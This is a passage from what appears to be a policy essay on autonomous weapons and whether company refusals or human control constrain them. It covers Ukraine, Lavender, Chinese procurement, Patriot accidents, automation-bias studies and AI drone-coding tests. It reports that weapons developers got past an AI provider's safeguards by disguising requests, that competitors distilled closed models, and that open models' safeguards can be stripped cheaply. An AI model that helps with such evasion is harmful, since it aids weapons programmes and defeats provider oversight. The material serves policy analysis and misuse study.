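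*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate how competition defeats restraint, since both sides rapidly made and used more drones despite international talks on limiting weapons. That is true of the number of drones, but the two sides have behaved less alike on human control. Russia has apparently used drones that choose targets over a city, while Ukraine says it has only tested such weapons. Ukraine depends on Western governments for weapons and money, which may give it a reason for restraint that Russia doesn't have. It is also possible that Ukraine is slower, or better at keeping its tests secret.

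### An earlier claim from Libya

In 2021, many news outlets announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon, relying on a report by a United Nations panel of experts about the civil war in Libya. The panel wrote that in March 2020 drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator.

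The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and its wording left open whether ordinary drones had made the attacks. It published a photograph of a Kargu-2's remains but no code or flight records showing that the drone had chosen targets. A pilot may have been controlling the drone even though it could work without a connection. STM's chief executive later said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

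The Libyan claim is therefore possible but poorly supported. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better because investigators recovered computers they could read. This took some luck, because if the Molniya's makers had encrypted the code, outsiders might now be disputing that strike too.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's best-known military AI systems recommend targets but do not fire weapons. The Gospel lists buildings, and Lavender lists people by scoring residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers then decide whether to bomb. Neither system is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, no matter how little the officers scrutinize the recommendations.

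The Israeli army wanted to find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said that it used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 its software produced 100 a day. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers of the war that began in October 2023. At one point, software called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

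Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, roughly a working week for five people. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. Checking only whether each target was male would have caught just the women among them. This kind of review is similar to the earlier example of the officer with ten seconds and a button.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This is partly compatible with the officers' accounts, because a database that combines sources can produce a ranking, and officers can ignore a rule that requires independent checks. The six officers' accounts supported each other, but all six were anonymous, and no outsider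 has examined the software or the approval records. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

Israeli army intelligence, mainly Unit 8200, built the software, so no AI company could have stopped it by refusing to supply a model. Cloud companies had a little more influence, and Microsoft cut off services to the same unit in 2025.

### What Chinese records show

China has owned an autonomous weapon since it bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s. Outsiders know much less about what it has built since, and they rely mostly on the army's contract notices and on official statements about how it expects to fight.

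Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examine what the Chinese military buys and from whom. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) covers 343 contracts for AI equipment, including software for intelligence analysis, maintenance, and vehicles that navigate and recognise targets. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms were still leading suppliers, but many of the contract winners were universities and young private companies. A Chinese programme that lost one of these suppliers would apparently have others to choose from.

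The procurement records are good evidence of what the army wants and who sells to it, but poor evidence of what its weapons do. A contract for target recognition doesn't show whether a person will approve the attack, because the same software can mark a tank on an officer's screen or steer a missile into it. The public notices also leave out the most secret purchases, and sellers have a reason to call ordinary equipment "intelligent" when the buyer has been told to buy AI.

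China's 2019 defence white paper predicts that "intelligent" warfare is approaching, which implies heavy use of AI but does not specify what role people would have. At the United Nations, China has proposed treating autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts for targets but accepts an order to return would fall outside that definition. China may have drafted it to protect its own programmes, or because it cares mainly about losing control. The Communist Party keeps strict control of its army and may distrust weapons that act alone, but no public record shows whether it has rejected any for that reason.

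### Did company promises bind any of these programmes?

| Country | What pushed autonomy | Main source of expertise | What a person does | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Jamming | Volunteers, drone makers and downloaded models | Chooses an area or site, for the most autonomous drones | Wrecks, examined mainly by Ukraine |
| Ukraine | Jamming and a larger enemy | Drone makers and downloaded models | Chooses the target, except in some tests | Statements by officials and one manufacturer |
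| Israel | Demand for more targets | Army intelligence | Approves each attack, sometimes within seconds | Anonymous officers, whom the army partly contradicts |
| China | Probably rivalry with the United States | State firms, private firms and universities | Unknown | Contract notices and doctrine |

There is no good evidence that a company's promise stopped or changed a weapon in any of these countries. Most of the suppliers had never made such a promise. The other suppliers' promises failed because the companies could not tell who was using their products. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but cannot track every unit through resellers, according to The Insider. Chinese researchers with army links adapted Llama even though Meta's terms prohibited military use. Anthropic does not offer its models in Russia but says that a freelance Russian team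 used Claude Code to work on software for attack drones (DroneXL (2026)).

Nvidia's case is especially discouraging for company commitments because governments were enforcing the same refusal by law. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile with a manufacturing date of March 2025, three years after Western countries had imposed broad export controls. CSIS identified 705 parts useful for AI in Russian drones, and American companies had made about 57% of the processors. A company's usage policy was unlikely to keep a computer that costs a few hundred dollars out of Russia when customs checks and criminal penalties could not. The controls may still have raised the price or delayed some drones, but nobody has published a good estimate.

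These cases support the substitution argument for weapons that need only a small computer and a narrow model. They don't show what would happen if a programme needed a frontier model that ran only on its developer's servers, where the developer could watch for misuse and cut off access. Three of the four countries were also at war, which makes governments less willing to accept limits of any kind. China was not at war, but its record is the hardest to interpret.

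The clearest restraint in any of the four countries is Ukraine's practice of letting people choose the targets in ordinary operations. No supplier appears to have demanded it. Ukraine has kept to it, at least officially, while fighting an enemy that apparently does not, which is more restraint than the prisoner's dilemma would predict. Terminal guidance may partly explain this, because it gave Ukraine most of the protection against jamming while still letting pilots choose the targets. If Russian jammers become able to cut the link before pilots can find a target, the same policy will put Ukraine at a much greater military disadvantage.

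## Tests of how scarce weapons expertise still is

The hiring argument depends on the assumption that a government must buy weapons expertise from people or companies that could refuse to sell it. If an AI model can do part of an engineer's job, the government needs fewer willing engineers, but it needs access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic published two kinds of evidence about this: tests of how well AI models write software for drones, and an account of people who had used Claude to work on weapons.

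### Simulated drone launches

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which several models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. In the main test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that researchers had marked in the first camera image, and the software had to fly it to the vehicle. After each launch, the model saw the result and could revise its code. Each model had twelve launches per trial and five trials at each of nine difficulty settings, for a total of 540 launches.

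Besides four versions of Claude, the researchers tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as cheap, good at coding and lacking guardrails.

| Share of launches that hit | Parked, brightly coloured car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
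| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5's 20% amounts to about 108 hits, about 48 of them on the parked, brightly coloured car. Kimi K3 had about nine hits, nearly all on the same car. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. Soldiers hide their vehicles, so the low scores are probably more relevant to a war than the 80%.

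The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 depended on the task. In a second test, the software had to drop a simulated payload within five metres of a target. When the target stood still, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights and Opus 5 almost never missed. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights and Opus 5 on 76%. A third test covered navigation when satellite signals were blocked or false. Kimi K3's drones ended up more than 100 metres from their destination, while Opus 5's came within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal was blocked rather than false. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

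The researchers had already chosen the target in the main test, so it measured terminal guidance. In the payload test, the software had to find the target with its own cameras, which is closer to what a lethal autonomous weapon does. But none of the drone tests required the software to tell a soldier from a civilian. The Future of Life Institute expected that to be much harder than hitting a target, and these scores don't show whether AI models have made it easier.

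Anthropic acknowledges that simulation cannot replace tests with real hardware. The simulated scenery was simpler than a real battlefield, which made the task easier, but the camera was worse than those on some real drones, which made it harder. The models also worked without the internet or a human partner, so Anthropic considers the scores "a floor rather than a ceiling". That view is reasonable for writing software but less so for building a weapon, because a team with perfect software would still need airframes, explosives and somewhere to test them.

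There are other reasons for caution. Nobody can calculate from the scores how many engineers Opus 5 replaces, because the researchers did not measure how much a model would help a real team and compared the models' drone software only with that of other models. They also ran only five trials per setting, and the twelve launches in a trial are not independent, because one good idea early on can improve all the later ones. Anthropic was also testing its own products against a competitor's. It used the results to argue for caution about open-weight models and for protecting the democracies' lead in AI chips, which would also help its business.

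Anthropic also tested models on some of the work that intelligence analysts do. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to match up and classify the accounts in a typical set of simulated social media posts, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. Its median error in working out where photographs had been taken was 37 kilometres, against 385 for Kimi K3. The best human players of a similar game, with different pictures, had a median error of 151 kilometres. An error of 37 kilometres is too large for aiming a weapon, but Mythos Preview also placed nearly a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre. Israel relied on a large intelligence unit to automate its search for targets, and a country without one might now get some of that ability from a general-purpose model.

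### Six cases from Anthropic's users

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts used for weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases. In four, the users were developing weapons or military software, and in the other two they were buying goods or gathering intelligence.

| User | Apparent link to a state | Work with Claude | How far it got |
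|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering cell in northern Yemen | Anthropic names no group or government | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One rocket test, which seems to have failed |
| Chinese developer of naval weapons | Probably tied to a defence manufacturer | System to intercept torpedoes | Specification, long proposal and some software |
| Russian freelance team | Not a state body, but claimed state funding | Swarm of autonomous attack drones | Simulation and tests on real circuit boards |
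| Chinese military researcher | Linked to the army's Academy of Military Sciences | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, one set in Taiwan |
| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Probably bought for state and defence customers | Finding goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents and letters to suppliers |
| Chinese defence intelligence writer | Wrote for senior party, military or security leaders | Research on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings and a 23-page report |

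The cell in Yemen is the clearest example of AI doing engineers' work. Its members used Claude "in place of human software engineers" and ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. They were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres and another set of missiles. Within hours of the rocket test, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control the area, which makes a Houthi programme likely but doesn't prove it. There is no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

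Only the Russian freelancers clearly set out to build a lethal autonomous weapon. They designed their drone swarm so that a small onboard language model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic does not report that any of the drones flew. The team had ties to a regional university and said the Russian defence ministry was among its funders, a claim Anthropic could not verify. Eight of its nine accounts did only ordinary freelance programming. If a few freelancers can get this far alongside their other work, the Russian government might not need a large team to build a prototype. Turning the prototype into a weapon that works at the front would be much harder.

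Anthropic says the users developing weapons already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. Claude therefore seems to have made small, competent teams more productive, but the cases don't show that it could turn someone with no training into a weapons engineer. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable of those it had detected. Anthropic is also the only party that has published the evidence.

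Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to each case, passed information about some of them to governments or other companies, and introduced new classifiers to block weapons work. Its safeguards had blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests, but others got through because the users disguised what they were doing. The bans left some capability in place, because the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude and the researcher planning attacks on air defences was running a second model on an internal network.

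Anthropic could investigate these people because they were using its own service. It can't monitor what American military users type into Claude in the same way, so its rule against autonomous weapons is easier to enforce against freelancers in Russia than against the Pentagon, which is far better able to build such weapons.

A state can also steal expertise, which gives the engineers who developed it no chance to refuse. The same account describes a hacking operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, that broke into the email of drone component makers and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers used Claude in their operations and spent several days working out how the stolen system was built.

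### Armed forces that run their own models

A company can't stop anyone from using a model they have already downloaded. The best public evidence that armed forces want such models comes from Chinese military tenders. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests for systems based on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Most of their examples concern analysis, hacking or propaganda, but one tender was for a DeepSeek system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

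There are few such tenders. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) reported a dozen that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months, on a procurement site that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. There is also some evidence of actual use. A senior engineer who had worked on two Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

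A request from May 2026 is the most relevant to engineers. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the Chinese military wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection, where they would help develop software and AI agents. The request does not show that the models wrote anything useful.

The Pentagon has moved in the same direction, partly because of Anthropic. On 1 May 2026 it signed agreements to put seven companies' AI on its classified networks. The seven include Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). According to TechSpot, Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, as calling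 open source "a new effort here at the department". He said that relying on any one partner was irresponsible and that one partner had not wanted to work on the Pentagon's terms. A refusal can therefore make the next one less effective, because the customer learns to keep a replacement ready.

None of these agreements shows that an open model controls an American weapon, but a demonstration by the company Scout AI suggests how a language model could. According to TechSpot, someone entered a command, and a large model planned the mission and delegated the work to models about a tenth of its size aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone destroyed an unarmed truck without anyone intervening in real time. Because the company ran the demonstration against a test target, it provides little evidence of how the system would perform under fire. It does weaken the assumption that a drone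 needs a radio link to a data centre to benefit from a language model.

Militaries can also acquire some of the abilities of closed models. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Baptista reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). This technique, called distillation, produces a smaller model that has some of the larger one's abilities and can run on local computers. The finding rests on more than 80 papers and patents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Researchers have reasons to exaggerate in papers and patents, but it would be odd for them to invent a dependence on American models.

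### What refusal can still do

If AI lets fewer engineers do the same work, refusal by individual engineers has less effect. In the earlier hiring example, if 150 people could do the work of 300, a shortage would begin only when 98.5% of engineers refused, instead of 97%. That difference matters little in the United States, which was never likely to run out of willing programmers. It could matter much more where talent is scarce, as it presumably is in northern Yemen or in a rich country's secret programme that can hire only people with security clearances. The effect would be smaller for work like Ulam's and Teller's on the hydrogen bomb, where the programme needed a new idea. AI models can now produce new ideas in mathematics, but the drone tests did not measure whether they could produce new ideas.

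Replacing engineers with a closed model also gives the model's developer more power. If a programme relied on Claude for half its software work, Anthropic could stop that half by closing a few accounts. If engineers did the same work, stopping it would take 150 resignations on the same day. But Anthropic can do this only where it can see the work and cut off access, as it could with the cell in Yemen but not with the Pentagon.

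Open-weight models take away much of this power where they are good enough. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that the gap has narrowed in some areas that matter for national security. It cites an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu that by September could build cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

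Hacking is a different task from drone guidance, and the gap on Anthropic's main test was still wide. Someone who could use only Kimi K3 would have got about one hit for every twelve that Opus 5 scored. For now, then, a company that keeps weapons developers off its best models denies them a capability they can't download. That advantage lasts only until an open model is good enough for the particular job, however far ahead the best closed model is. Open models already seem to be good enough for some jobs, since the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia apparently found its targets with a narrow model.

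How long the gap lasts also depends on whether companies can stop others from copying their models. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was behind more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, in an effort to extract its abilities (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). Beijing has rejected similar claims by American intelligence agencies. If Anthropic is right, some of Kimi K3's abilities may have come from Claude, and a firm that wants its refusal to matter has to protect its models from competitors as well as from weapons developers.

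Complaints from Chinese military experts give some support to the argument that armies give up little by accepting safety constraints. The Jamestown Foundation reports that these experts have complained that a compact version of DeepSeek sometimes recommends overly aggressive attacks, and that some want to pair such models with measures that keep people in authority. DeepSeek itself does not seem to have asked for this. The experts were worried about whether the system would work and who would answer for its decisions, as we would expect of an army if the argument is right. However, they were writing in journals, and the Chinese army may not follow their advice.

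Constraints could also become harder to keep if small teams can write targeting software. An army would then face more opponents whose drones attack without human approval, so its own rule requiring that approval may put it at a greater disadvantage. AI also speeds up programming more than it speeds up field tests. If a new version of a drone's software takes ten weeks to write and six to test, testing takes up 38% of the schedule. If AI cuts the writing to two weeks, testing takes up 75%, and a manager with a deadline has a much stronger reason to skip it.

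## What human control and testing cost

A safety constraint can require more money or staff, delay a weapon's delivery to troops, or make it less effective in battle. These effects differ so much between constraints that the cheap-constraints argument can hold for some but not others.

### Two ways to run a Patriot battery

Crews of the Patriot air-defence system can switch between human approval and human supervision, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived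 too fast for a person to control each step of the defence.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did damage. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%.

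Software that was almost always right could still produce that figure. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the period when Iraq fired those nine missiles. The Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but there were so few real targets that nearly a fifth of the engagements were mistakes.

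After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a human check by keeping launchers on standby, so the system could track an object but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The F/A-18 was lost under this arrangement. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired. The check imposed almost no burden, but it failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would do.

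The Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a missile often arrives before anyone can give approval. The crew in the Tornado incident had less than ten seconds to decide. The new rule led to no casualties because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, but one missile hitting a crowded base could have killed far more than three people. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, which suggests that a military will keep even a very dangerous restriction while few missiles are being fired at it.

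Friendly fire can also happen under direct human control. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets. Preliminary findings reported by Air Data News suggest that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired all three missiles, which would mean a pilot made the mistake.

### What a competent supervisor costs

Human supervision is a demanding constraint even though someone usually sits at the console anyway. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then correcting it within seconds. Hawley complains that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" of air defences often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. The general who asked for a study of the 2003 accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

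Good supervisors need long training and have to stay in the job, so human control mostly takes soldiers' time. After 1991, the Army cut both the training of Patriot crews and the experience it expected of them. After the 2003 deaths, it taught operators to question the system's identifications, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other posts before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

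The Army also tried adding staff. It decided that two people in a van were no longer enough to control Patriot engagements, and tested a larger command post with new software. The unit trained for most of a year, from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, but during the test it still made mistakes like those of 2003 far too often. Army evaluators found that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the training standard provided. According to Hawley, this finding was mostly ignored in the request to release the software to the troops.

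### When there is time to ask

Human approval is much cheaper when the target can't move and the attacker isn't under threat.

| Target | Time to decide | What requiring approval does |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge, with a working radio link | Hours or days | Delays the attack by minutes |
| A moving lorry, with a working link | Often minutes | Sometimes lets the lorry escape |
| A vehicle protected by a jammer | Until the video fails | Defeats the attack if the pilot has not yet chosen the target |
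| An incoming ballistic missile | Sometimes under ten seconds | May let the missile hit |

Human control is probably easier to staff than it used to be. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the corps added 20 more people to check the first group's work, the total would still be only 2% of the earlier number. Most of the 2,000 presumably gathered and moved information and did not approve attacks, so the comparison shows that an army can spare people for more checking, but not how much staff time each check takes.

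The same software also creates more to check, because it lets armies find and attack lawful targets faster and in greater numbers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If a careful check takes ten minutes, ten targets a day would occupy one analyst for less than two hours, while 1,000 would take 167 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large army can easily find that many, so a staff shortage is unlikely to fully explain why Israeli officers spent only 20 seconds on each name in Gaza, if they did. Kahn and colleagues think early reports probably got that figure wrong.

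### Paying to keep the pilot connected

A fibre-optic drone keeps its pilot in control despite jamming. It unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and steering commands that would otherwise go by radio.

| | Radio-controlled drone | Fibre-optic drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price in April 2025 | About $400 | About $800 |
| Usual range | About 19 km for a basic model | 15 to 25 km |
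| Longest reported range | 110 km, for a $500 model | 50 km |
| Main weakness | Jamming | A damaged or severed cable |

The prices come from DroneXL (2025). The cost per hit matters more to an army than the price per drone, and it equals that price divided by the share of drones that hit. A fibre-optic drone costs twice as much as a radio drone, so it is the better buy if it hits more than twice as often. If jamming lets one radio drone in five hit its target, each hit costs $2,000. If half the fibre-optic drones hit, each hit costs $1,600, and the army saves money by keeping the pilot in control.

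These hit rates are invented, but both armies in Ukraine have bought fibre-optic drones in large numbers without any supplier insisting on human control. *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, from Euromaidan Press, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry delivered that many in less than four months, at least 2.7 times the previous year's pace. This is probably the best example of the cheap-constraints argument working in a war, because the armies wanted drones that resist jamming and human control came with them.

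Fibre-optic drones are limited by the length of their cable. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres for most units, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. Russia's V2U, which apparently chooses its own targets, flies 40 to 60 kilometres. Radio drones can fly further still, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) shows, but the pilot needs a radio link that works the whole way. An army that wants to hit supply lorries far behind the front therefore has to protect a radio link, accept more failures or give the drone more autonomy.

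The cable is also heavy and easily damaged. One Ukrainian squad commander expected each operator to fail five or six missions while learning, which would cost $4,000 to $4,800 in lost drones. Ukraine imports all its optical fibre, and DroneXL (2026) links a rise in its price to demand from AI data centres. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so fibre doesn't help an army that wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers.

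### Limits on place, time and target

Limits on where a weapon may search, and for how long, can be almost free to add if its software already navigates reliably. Their main drawback is in battle. A lorry moving at 30 kilometres an hour crosses a two-kilometre square in four minutes, so a drone confined to the square will often lose it. The limit would not hinder an attack on a parked column. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended a similar limit, safe corridors through which friendly aircraft could return. Pilots must then follow set routes, which an enemy who discovers them might also use.

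A limit on target types can fail even when everyone obeys it. In 2003 the Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. They were therefore supposed to fire only at targets with nobody aboard. But the system mistook the Tornado for one kind of missile and the F/A-18 for the other, and three people died. Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised weapons that fire at objects has the same weakness, because it protects people only if the software can identify the object.

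Legal review mostly takes up lawyers' time. Ten lawyers at an assumed, generous $300,000 a year each would add $3 million, which is 0.3% of even the $1 billion in the Pentagon's regular 2027 budget request for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The delay probably matters more, especially if a supplier changes the software every few weeks and the lawyers have to review it again. Legal review also depends on expensive testing, because lawyers can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians unless somebody has measured how often it fails.

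### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human approval is worth requiring only if the person sometimes refuses for good reasons. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for distrusting one without good reason.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

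People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew the most. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust targeting software more.

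Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

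The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. It should cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 easier trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet and to count keeping a correct answer as rejecting the advice.

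Training may explain why the cadets did better, but so may greater knowledge of AI, because the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about it. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Participants in both studies also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the software's answer first, so the studies may understate how often officers would follow it. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the recommendation until the officer has made a judgement. This would add only a little time per target where the officer has independent evidence to look at.

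Other experiments have found both overtrust in AI and aversion to it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants often reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random. But *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack might harm many bystanders. Software that explained its recommendations reduced this aversion, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre also found, in realistic simulations, that people may give an AI tool's data no weight.

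The Israeli result is encouraging for anyone who fears that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. It also means that requiring human approval makes a military less effective even when there is plenty of time, because officers will turn down some correct recommendations. Distrust of the software can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

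None of these experiments put lives at stake. Their results vary too much to give a single rate at which human checks catch errors. An army that doesn't measure how its own officers perform can't know whether requiring their approval has any effect.

### Cutting the office that checks the tests

Congress requires the Pentagon to have an independent office that oversees operational tests, which are trials of a weapon under realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, and the office checks whether they are good enough. An independent check is useful because a programme manager with a deadline may want to skip tests, as happened with the Osprey.

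In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The official reason, according to Military Times (2025), was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth said in a video that the change would get troops what they need faster, according to Defense One.

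Cutting 49 jobs can't save $300 million, since even at $250,000 each they would cost about $12 million. Most of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably from the contractors who supported the office. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* notes that the order also ended their work, and predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the Pentagon saves. That prediction is plausible, but it will take years to test.

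Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, warned that cuts to the Pentagon's test office put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Warren's office also complained that the test office had stopped overseeing one of the Army's highest-priority aircraft programmes. The dispute continued into August 2026, when the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter about a review of the test office by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

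The cuts don't show that the Pentagon has stopped testing autonomous weapons, because the services can still run tests and the office oversees weapons of every kind. Hegseth may also have believed that much of the office's work was redundant. But $300 million is only about 0.5% of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon later requested for drones and autonomy, so it could easily have afforded to keep the office intact. Testing also doesn't need a radio link or slow a weapon down in battle, so the competitive loss that makes armies drop human approval in the game between North and South doesn't explain the cuts well. Hegseth gave speed as one of his reasons. If he believed that oversight delayed weapons the troops needed, the small saving was secondary, and showing him that testing costs little money would not have changed his mind.

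## Surveys of engineers, officers and the public

The substitution argument holds only if enough skilled people are willing to build autonomous weapons, even if many others refuse. Its critics often hope that voters will restrain governments. Researchers have surveyed engineers, the public, and some of the officers who might have to fight alongside these weapons.

### What AI specialists said in 2019 and 2020

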